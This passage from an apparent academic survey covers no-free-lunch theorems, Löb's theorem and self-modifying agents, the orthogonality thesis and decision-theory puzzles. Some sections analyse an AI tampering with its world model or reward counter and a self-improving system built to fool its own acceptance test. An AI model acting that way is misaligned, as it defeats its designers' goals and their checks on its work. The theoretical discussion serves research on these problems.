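An alternative is to give simpler problems more weight, as Solomonoff's mixture does. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that some learner beats random guessing under this weighting. Suppose the learner has seen the labels of all but a few items. If they are all 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, whichever has the lower expected error. The function that labels everything 1 has a very short program, so its weight stays above a fixed amount however many items there are. A function with exceptions only among the last few items needs a longer program to specify where they are, so its weight shrinks towards 0 as the number of items grows. The learner therefore does better than random guessing when all the labels so far are 1, and no worse otherwise.

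Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They get a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest function fitting the labels. If a small share θ of n items has labels, and describing the true function takes K bits, the learner's error is at most about 2K/(θn), leaving aside some constants. With a million items, 10 per cent of them labelled, and a function of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 2 per cent.

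The learner needs a varied sample of labelled items. Suppose each of the 16 four-bit strings is labelled with its first bit. If the learner is trained on only the first eight, from 0000 to 0111, every label in its sample is 0. The simplest guess is that all labels are 0, which is wrong for every remaining string. Choosing the training items by coin tosses makes such a one-sided sample very unlikely. No program can implement the learner exactly, because finding the simplest function that fits the labels is uncomputable.

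Favoring simple functions helps search much less. Everitt and colleagues give each function f a weight proportional to 2^(−K(f)) and prove that some search methods beat others once there are enough points. But they also prove that, for every method, the expected number of checks needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points.

A function can be simple and still hard to search. Suppose one point among a million has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. Describing this function takes about 20 bits for the position of the 1, plus a short instruction. Yet if every position is equally likely, any search method needs about 500,000 checks on average to find the 1. A predictor that always answers 0 makes only one mistake on the same function, but a search has to find the point where that mistake occurs.

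For computable search methods, Everitt and colleagues also give a proof that constructs a bad function from the method itself. A short program simulates the method on every possible function and outputs one on which the method does as badly as possible. This function is at most a little more complex than the method, so the simplicity prior always gives it some weight. When the score is the time taken to find the maximum, a simpler program can run the method, answer 0 to every check, and put the 1 at the last point the method reaches.

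These bad cases may carry very little weight. For a search method with a 100-bit program, the guaranteed weight is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Everitt and colleagues therefore regard the result as mainly theoretical, and one method may still be far faster than another.

Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind simply assume a particular prior. They do, and that prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Whether simpler problems are more common is an empirical question.

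### How compressible real data are

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used an ordinary compression program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to decompress it. After they shuffled the data, it compressed to only 836.7 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, or 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. If all datasets of these sizes were equally likely, the chance of getting ones this compressible would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of a billion.

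Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a model built for one kind of data could learn another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on the images. The images had none of the spatial patterns these networks are designed for, but the networks still predicted well. The researchers could explain most of this performance by how compressible the trained networks were.

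Language models also turned out to favour simple sequences. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions did so more strongly. In another test, GPT-2 models of three sizes each generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated:

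| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasize that even untrained models are biased toward simplicity. The difference is statistically clear because there are so many strings, but it is less than half a bit out of 98. On this test, nearly all of the bias came from training on text.

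They also combined a small image model, which did well on small datasets, with a large one that did well on a large dataset, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the better model on both the small dataset CIFAR-10, where it scored 93.9 per cent, and the much larger ImageNet, where it scored 81.1 per cent. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0 per cent, below the small model's 75.2.

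These results show that many real datasets are far from random and that quite different ones share some structure. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show that all problems are like this. The sample is also biased, because people tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find patterns. According to Sterkenburg, several other groups have used Solomonoff's ideas since 2023 to try to explain why deep learning works. He still considers it a basic lesson that every learning method needs assumptions that hold in some circumstances and fail in others.

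### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how such a lesson can be compatible with the many theorems that favour one learning method over another. They point out that most standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. The no-free-lunch theorems apply once the user has fixed the model, but the method can still be good at using whatever model it receives.

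Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error on a new draw exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the model by at most √(ln N / (2n)), where N is the number of hypotheses and n the number of examples. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the hypothesis with the most training errors, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst hypothesis's error.

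This guarantee holds even when labels are random, but it is then worthless because every hypothesis, including the best, is wrong about half the time on unseen cases. The method is useful only if the model contains a good hypothesis, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise finds that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

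Every inference needs some assumption, but inferences need not all share one, such as the assumption that nature is uniform. A doctor and an astronomer, for example, can rely on different assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought David Hume had missed this by confusing the order of the quantifiers, much as Scriven did about prediction. Each assumption still needs support, which usually comes from earlier experience and further assumptions, so the problem of justifying induction remains. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that their distinction is less clear for deep learning, where it is hard to separate the method from the model.

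### Whether general intelligence is possible

Some writers have drawn a much larger conclusion, that an AI that became better than people in some areas would have to become worse in others. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* discusses two of them, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Kelly argued in *Wired* that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, because "You can only have tradeoffs." Hoel linked this idea to the no-free-lunch theorems and pointed to savants, who excel at one skill but have serious difficulties with others.

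The post agrees that no mind can be best at every conceivable problem, but argues that an AI only has to be good at the problems that matter for influencing the world. It adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what Hoel's view predicts. Human brains also face limits that computers don't, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy that neurons use.

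The theorems support the critic. They imply that a method's successes on some problems are offset by failures on others, but nearly all of those offsetting failures are on patternless problems. A learner that expects the sky to stay blue does worse in worlds where the sky changes colour at random intervals chosen to surprise it, but this doesn't affect its performance in our world. The theorems also don't favour specialists over generalists, since both have the same average performance across all problems. If the theorems ruled out general intelligence, they would also rule out human general intelligence.

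A generalist can be built out of specialists. A predictor that combines 1,000 specialists does almost as well as the best of them on any long sequence, by the regret bound for mixtures. The penalty is larger in search, but a method that takes turns among ten specialist searches needs at most about ten times as many checks as the fastest one. Running all the specialists also takes more computing power, which could be a serious trade-off of the kind Kelly has in mind. But the no-free-lunch theorems don't account for computing power, so the case for such a trade-off has to come from engineering.

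Kelly and Hoel's argument from the theorems to a limit on general intelligence works only if the problems an agent actually faces are as patternless as the average possible problem, or at least if gains on some of them cause losses on others. Their critics must assume that real problems share enough lasting structure for one system to exploit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that experience already favours the critics' assumption, because general learning would otherwise be "essentially futile".

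Wolpert could fairly answer that past success guarantees nothing about new problems unless we assume that the future resembles the past. But if we reject that assumption and treat all problems as equally likely, the past failures of AI systems are also no evidence about whether the next system will fail.

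## Löb's theorem and agents that build successors with the same goal

An agent can hand its work to a successor, which may be a new machine or a rewritten version of its own program. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that an agent that acts only on mathematical proof cannot approve a successor that reasons the way it does, even if the successor would be safe.

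### What an agent needs from its successor

A fixed-goal agent has a reason to give its successor the same goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains that an agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now. Suppose an agent that wants more trees considers building a successor that wants more roads. It predicts that this successor would plant fewer trees, so it rejects the plan.

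The successor could still pursue the right goal badly, so the agent must also trust the successor's reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a successor is worth building only if it is more capable than the agent, and that the agent's environment includes even its own future self. If the agent could work out all of the successor's decisions in advance, it would have little need for the successor.

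*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The principle is that an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do has to base its trust on the successor's general properties, such as acting only on valid proofs. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it, so that it repeats down the generations like tiles across a floor.

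### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let P be any sentence. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that even a reliable system T proves "if T proves P, then P" only for the sentences P that it can prove anyway. If P is 0 = 1, this conditional amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case.

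The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's coding provides such a sentence. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". The following reasoning can then take place inside T:

1. Suppose that T proves L.
2. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because this is equivalent to L.
3. T also proves "T proves L", because T can check any proof.
4. From these two theorems, T proves P.
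5. By the assumption, P is true.

This establishes "if T proves L, then P". That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. Because that proof can be checked within T, T also proves "T proves L", and P follows.

The argument needs little more than the first three assumptions that Chalmers made about a reasoner's beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also make these assumptions, and become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these standard logics. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

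### Approving a successor that uses the same theory

Consider an agent that performs an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. By reading the successor's program, it can prove that the successor will perform an action b only if T proves "b is safe". It therefore needs T to prove

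if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe

for every action b the successor might take. But by Löb's theorem, T then proves "b is safe" for all of them, however dangerous they are. If T can also prove that one of these actions is unsafe, T is inconsistent. With a sound T, the agent never finds the proof it needs, and it does not build the successor.

The obstacle only prevents approval in advance. If the successor hands over its proof that b is safe, the agent can check the proof and then approve b. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the related proposal of letting the second agent think but not act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean that it can't change some parts of its program. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so this arrangement could be useful, but the old agent has to stay in charge of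 every action.

The obstacle also affects agents that maximize expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component. The component proposes an action and a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

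This agent does at least as well as its fallback, provided that T's theorems are true. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design, because T cannot prove that its own theorems are true. A theory can include an axiom stating that its own theorems are true, but by Löb's theorem, such a theory proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

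### A weaker theory in each generation

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus axioms stating the same about T₁. Three generations could then go as follows:

- The first agent uses T₂. Since T₂ proves that anything T₁ proves to be safe is safe, the agent can approve a successor that uses T₁.
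- The second agent uses T₁ and approves a successor that uses T₀, for the same reason.
- The third agent uses T₀, which has no axiom about its own reliability, so it cannot approve a fourth agent like itself.

Fallenstein and Soares start their example at T₇, which allows seven rewrites, but consider this unsatisfactory. A designer could instead start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, or combine all these theories into T_ω and let the first agent choose a number when it builds its successor. But every such chain stops, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, a fact also used to prove Goodstein's theorem.

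The later agents are weaker only in what they could prove with unlimited time. They may have faster hardware and better search methods, and even the third agent can use all of set theory, which is enough for nearly all of mathematics. It has mainly lost the ability to approve another generation.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Fallenstein and Soares use a similar 2013 result of Fallenstein's. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about any statement that every whole number has some property a program can check, such as "for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". No theory in the sequence proves its own reliability, so Löb's theorem does not rule the sequence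 out, and an agent can move from one theory to the next forever.

The restriction to this type of statement is less severe than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares show that "this action earns at least as much total discounted reward as the fallback" can take the required form if the rewards and discount factors are rational numbers that a program can compute.

### Putting the task off for ever

Too much trust in a successor causes a different failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each round, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way every round, and nobody ever presses the button.

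Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that its future self's proofs are reliable, so it presses the button at once and avoids the paradox. They conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how set theory solves the paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

Fallenstein's infinite sequence of theories passes this test. If an agent waits only when it has proved that someone will press the button, and its theory is sound, then someone will press it.

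### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could instead settle for being very confident in its successor. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Chalmers similarly traced the problem in Penrose's argument to certainty.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed a system of this kind in 2013. It assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2" gets a probability of exactly 1/2, but the system can't determine whether the value is exactly 1/2 or slightly more or less. An agent using this system has nearly complete knowledge of its own beliefs. But Fallenstein found in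 2014 that the procrastination paradox still arises in almost the same form.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* reports that these probabilities are guaranteed to converge to the correct values over time, and that the method's form of self-reference avoids the sharpest Löbian problems. The method is too slow for large-scale use. Convergence is also a weaker assurance than proof for an agent that must decide about a successor today, because it doesn't limit how wrong today's probabilities can be.

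Demski and colleagues prove results about tiling without requiring the agent to prove that its successor is reliable. In their first result, the agent chooses its whole policy before it observes anything, picking the one with the highest expected utility. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour, so an agent loses no utility merely for leaving its program unchanged. For any policy that involves rewriting the agent, another policy then produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. The two have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

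This proof is very short because it leaves out the hard part, which is trusting a later computation. Here, one computation has already made every decision. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses each action separately, which can have a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red now, so it would do better to rewrite itself to always press green.

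They prove that this agent has no motive to rewrite itself if such failures of coordination never occur, but they call that a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They replace it with narrower assumptions, such as that each rewrite changes the agent's response to only one observation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes another of these assumptions, about how well the agent predicts its own later choices. A rewrite can then look better than leaving the program alone by at most the size of the error in that prediction. The agent's motive to rewrite itself disappears only if this error shrinks to 0 as the agent learns.

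*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. All of these approaches leave some chance that the successor is worse than the agent believes.

### Hibbard's finite universe

Hibbard argues that an agent in our universe need not face the obstacle. The proofs of Gödel's theorems rely on an infinite set of whole numbers, but a physicist has estimated that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years. An agent could therefore reason about its actions in a theory with finitely many objects.

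His example is an arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in which 2 + 1 is 0. To find out whether every x has a y such that x + y = 0, we can try all nine pairs. The same method settles every statement in the theory, so the theory is complete and consistent. Its consistency is a statement about all proofs, and there are more proofs than numbers to code them. The theory therefore can't express its own consistency, and Löb's proof can't be carried out in it.

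Hibbard is right about this, but to approve a successor in advance, the agent needed to establish that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. A theory that cannot refer to all of the successor's proofs cannot express this, so the agent has to verify the successor's behaviour in some other way.

Trying every case works with three numbers, but takes far too long for a realistic successor. Hibbard accepts that an agent may lack the resources for this. He suggests describing the successor with equations and procedures instead of tables, and searching for ordinary proofs from those. These proofs may be much shorter, and may be enough for a simple successor. But if the successor makes its own decisions by searching for proofs, the agent would again need to rely on proofs it hasn't seen.

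Limiting proof length does not by itself remove the problem. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and it applies to agents that reason about such proofs in a system like Peano arithmetic. An agent can avoid this theorem by checking every possible proof up to the length limit, but that is again an exhaustive search.

In a finite world, a large enough computer could certify any particular successor by exhaustive checking, so the obstacle does not rule out certification in principle. But exhaustive checking requires a verifier far more powerful than the successor, and the agent usually wants a successor more powerful than itself.

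Hibbard also doubts that proof is worth the effort. Any proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about which environments are likely and whether the agent's memory is reliable, so he considers it no more certain than a statistical estimate. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it on their successors' programs when they need very high confidence.

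### Rewriting on proof and rewriting on tests

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for an agent that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. One part of its program interacts with the environment and can work in any way. Another part searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it will yield more expected reward than continuing the search. If it finds both, the machine switches, and it can replace any part of itself, including the proof search. Schmidhuber showed that every such switch is optimal in the sense that waiting for a better one would not have increased the expected reward.

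According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Löbian obstacle applies to the Gödel machine. The machine cannot prove that another Gödel machine with the same theory is reliable, so it can only switch to one with a weaker theory. It must also prove that switching is better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine can approve any program, and might by luck approve the best one. It therefore can't prove that any switch is strictly better than not switching.

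Even without this problem, a machine that requires proof would miss some improvements, for much the same reason a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof checker that approves only real improvements misses infinitely many of them.

In recent self-improving systems, a language model proposes a change to its code, prompts or tools, and a test suite, reward model or automated reviewer accepts or rejects it. Systems that automate research have the same structure, with one model running experiments and another reviewing the results. None of these systems has to prove that its next version is reliable, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle, which applies to agents that require proof, use one fixed theory, and want to approve in advance a successor that relies on the same theory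 or a stronger one. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* notes that current alignment research does not rely on proof-based self-verification, and the obstacle is one reason for this.

A diagonal argument also limits systems that accept changes based on test results. For any automatic test that always finishes, Moser and colleagues construct a new version of the system that runs the test on itself, then works badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test misjudges it. Randomizing the test does not help. If a randomized test were right about every version with probability at least 2/3, a program could compute the exact probability of acceptance by checking every possible sequence of coin tosses, and so judge every version correctly, which the construction rules out. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to build such a version, though a system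 that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them.

A time limit removes this difficulty. If each version gets T steps to finish its task, the test takes more than T steps, so a version that tried to run it would run out of time and score 0. Moser and colleagues show that trying every proposal on a finite list then finds an improvement in the timed score whenever there is one.

But the timed score can rise while the system gets worse. In a version of their example with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another:

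| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test can't detect the loss of answers that would arrive after its time limit, even though nothing in this example refers to itself or tries to fool the test. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. It is an open question how fast a system could get worse if its proposals adapted to the schedule of these checks.

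## Goals and problems that refer to the agent

An agent that builds a successor has a reason to pass on its goal, whatever that goal is. Most of the goals discussed so far, such as planting trees or getting a button pressed, don't mention the agent. When a goal does mention the agent, it can be impossible for that agent to achieve, however capable it is.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could in principle have almost any final goal (one that it pursues for its own sake). He called this the orthogonality thesis because it says that intelligence and goals can vary independently, like axes at right angles. The thesis contradicts the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality and follow it.

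In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. One of his exceptions is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself. Suppose the agent reasons in a system F, and the more intelligent version would use a stronger system F₁. If F₁ is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so the weaker F can't prove that sentence either. The agent could improve itself until it uses F₁, but its goal would then refer to a still more intelligent version that uses F₂, and so on without end, as in Lucas's game of adding Gödel sentences. An agent that wanted to prove only the Gödel sentence of F₁ could succeed by adopting a system that has this sentence as an axiom.

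Armstrong's other exceptions are easier to achieve. An earlier draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, includes the goal "I want to be an idiot!" An agent with this goal could start at any level of intelligence but would soon make itself less intelligent. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be an idiot.

He therefore excludes goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

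### A goal that no agent achieves

An agent can be unable to achieve a goal even if the goal doesn't refer to intelligence. One example is the goal "bring about a state that this agent never brings about". An agent that achieved it would have brought about a state that it never brings about, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is a program, so it applies to people and AIXI too. Choosing actions by a hidden coin toss doesn't help, because the goal refers to what the agent actually does, not to a prediction of what it will do.

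A simpler version shows the diagonal. Suppose agents A1, A2 and A3 each leave a switch up or down, and goal n is that the switch ends in the opposite position from the one in which An leaves it:

| | Leaves the switch | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | up | **fails** | succeeds | fails |
| A2 | down | succeeds | **fails** | succeeds |
| A3 | up | fails | succeeds | **fails** |

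Every agent fails at the goal that refers to it, although each goal only requires someone to leave a switch in a certain position. If A1 left the switch down instead, goal 1 would require the switch to be up. A1 fails whatever it does, so it can't have chosen badly. Its failure resembles Lucas's inability to assert Whiteley's sentence about Lucas.

This goal is short and doesn't mention intelligence, so Armstrong's restrictions don't exclude it. But it isn't a counterexample to the thesis, which is about the goals an intelligent agent can have, not the ones it can achieve. Armstrong notes that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. By the same reasoning, an intelligent agent could want to prove the Gödel sentence of its smarter self and never succeed, so Armstrong may not have needed that exception.

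Whether an agent whose only goal is impossible counts as intelligent depends on how we measure intelligence. Armstrong's criterion is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, and by that criterion the agent has no intelligence. If we instead measure how well it solves problems along the way, such as proving lemmas or raising money for research, it may be very intelligent.

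He has a better reason to exclude goals like becoming an idiot. The thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, and a goal that specifies the agent's intelligence is a trivial exception. This exception doesn't support the view that intelligent machines will become moral. But his wording excludes too much, because the goal of becoming more intelligent also refers to the agent's intelligence, and a highly intelligent agent could easily have it.

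### Goals about a world that contains the agent

Some critics think the exception is far wider. A chess-playing AI can have a goal about only the board. But an AI whose goal is to change the physical world is part of that world, so its model of the world has to include the AI.

Suppose an AI with a goal about the world has a world model, a value function that rates situations in that model, and a search procedure that looks for actions that lead to high ratings. A powerful search may find that the easiest way to get a high rating is to tamper with the model until it shows a wonderful world. The AI would then stop improving the real world. The critics conclude that the AI must also value keeping its model accurate, so a powerful AI can't have just any goal about the world.

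The best reply is that an accurate model is useful for almost any goal. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and considers tampering with its model. It has to evaluate this plan with its current model, which correctly predicts that the plan will produce few paperclips. So the AI rejects the plan, and it protects its model for the same reason it protects its paperclip factory. Armstrong makes a similar point about power and intelligence, which are useful for most final goals without being part of them.

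The goal of an AI that tampers with its paperclip counter may have been a high count all along. If so, the AI achieved its goal, and its designers were wrong about what that goal was. That could be disastrous for the designers, but it doesn't show that intelligence limits which goals are possible.

As the critics say, nobody has a complete theory of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. But a goal about such a world is diagonal only if success depends on reversing something the agent does.

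### Paying for choices and paying for algorithms

Problems can also refer to the agent. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) defines a problem as fair if the payoffs depend only on the agent's choices and policy, and not directly on its algorithm. For example, a problem that pays $10 to any agent that chooses X is fair. It would be unfair if it paid only agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet, since an agent that chose X for another reason would get nothing.

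A problem that involves a predictor can be fair in this sense. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone, or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box; otherwise she left it empty. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take one box get $990,000 on average, and agents that take both get $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider this problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box.

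Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it causes, recommend taking both boxes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both always adds $1,000. They argue that the predictor rewards irrational people.

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that moderately accurate predictors of human choices are feasible today, since they only need to exploit statistical patterns. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If the agent is a deterministic program, however, anyone with a copy and a fast enough computer can simulate it.

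### When every choice is wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a predictor that punishes every option. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Death has already predicted perfectly where she will be, and will be waiting there. She values survival at $1,000,000. Suppose she can also buy a truly random coin for $1 and let it decide:

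| Choice | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | $0 |
| Flee | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Toss the coin | 1/2 | $499,499 |

Without the coin, she should stay and save the $1,000. With the coin, she survives half the time, which is worth $500,000, and pays an average of $500 for travel plus $1 for the coin. As in the bit game, the coin works only if the predictor can't foresee how it will land.

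Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that follows causal decision theory would refuse to buy the coin, because it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice. Death can be in only one of the two cities, so the agent calculates that at least one of them offers a 50 per cent or better chance of survival. It therefore sees no reason to pay for a coin that offers 50 per cent. The agent wants to survive as much as any other, but fails because of how it evaluates its options.

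A much weaker predictor can still exploit an agent of this kind. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller with two boxes that cost $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds $3 with probability 0.25 and loses 25 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist reasons that at least one of the boxes contains $3, so one of them must have at least a 50 per cent chance of containing it. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys a box.

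The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The causal decision theorist then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

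If the buyer in the original offer uses a hidden coin to choose between the boxes, he finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin, which she may foresee even if she can't foresee the result. This is still a fair problem, because the payoff depends on the buyer's policy. He can again avoid a loss by buying nothing.

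The coin also has to be independent of the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a seller who predicts the buyer's choice by simulating him. If the simulated coin always lands the same way as the real one, the buyer always chooses an empty box, so he should again buy nothing.

### An offer that rules out the perfect agent

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reduces the offer to two options. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can both know the value of each option and always choose the better one, because whichever option it chooses, the other pays more.

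This is a diagonal argument against perfect rationality, but a sensible agent loses nothing because of it. No agent can get the 1, because choosing the second option makes it worth 0. A deterministic agent can get at most 1/2, and it can get that every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a learning agent that does so. It keeps a list of strategies, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. Whenever a strategy's promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent tests the strategy repeatedly, and it may reject the strategy only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised ones. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If it faces the offer repeatedly, it learns to take the sure 1/2. A program with limited computing time can carry out this method.

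They call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but they point out that games between agents have the same elements, since a player may know another player's program and benefit from proving its predictions wrong.

### Is it arbitrary to exclude unfair problems?

The seller makes a new prediction for each buyer, but one can also design a problem around a single method and give it to every player. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, does this for any decision theory X. A player must choose between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, which contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it and is empty otherwise. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and players who take the other box get $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and the other players get $1,000.

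The payoff depends only on which box the player takes, not on which theory the player follows, so this problem is fair if the definition is taken literally. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar game, in which the player must act differently from a copy of their imaginary agent Fiona, and find it intuitively unfair to her. They would rather compare her result in that game with another agent Carl's result in the game "act differently from Carl". They admit that they don't know how to convert problems like this in general.

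In the bit game, the conversion only requires replacing the copy of A with a copy of whichever agent is playing. B gets a perfect score in the original environment only because it plays against a copy of A. In the converted environment, both agents get 0.

Skalse considers the reply that followers of X and followers of another theory face different problems, because players know which theory they follow and so have different beliefs about how their choice relates to the boxes. He thinks this may be right, but notes that it would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

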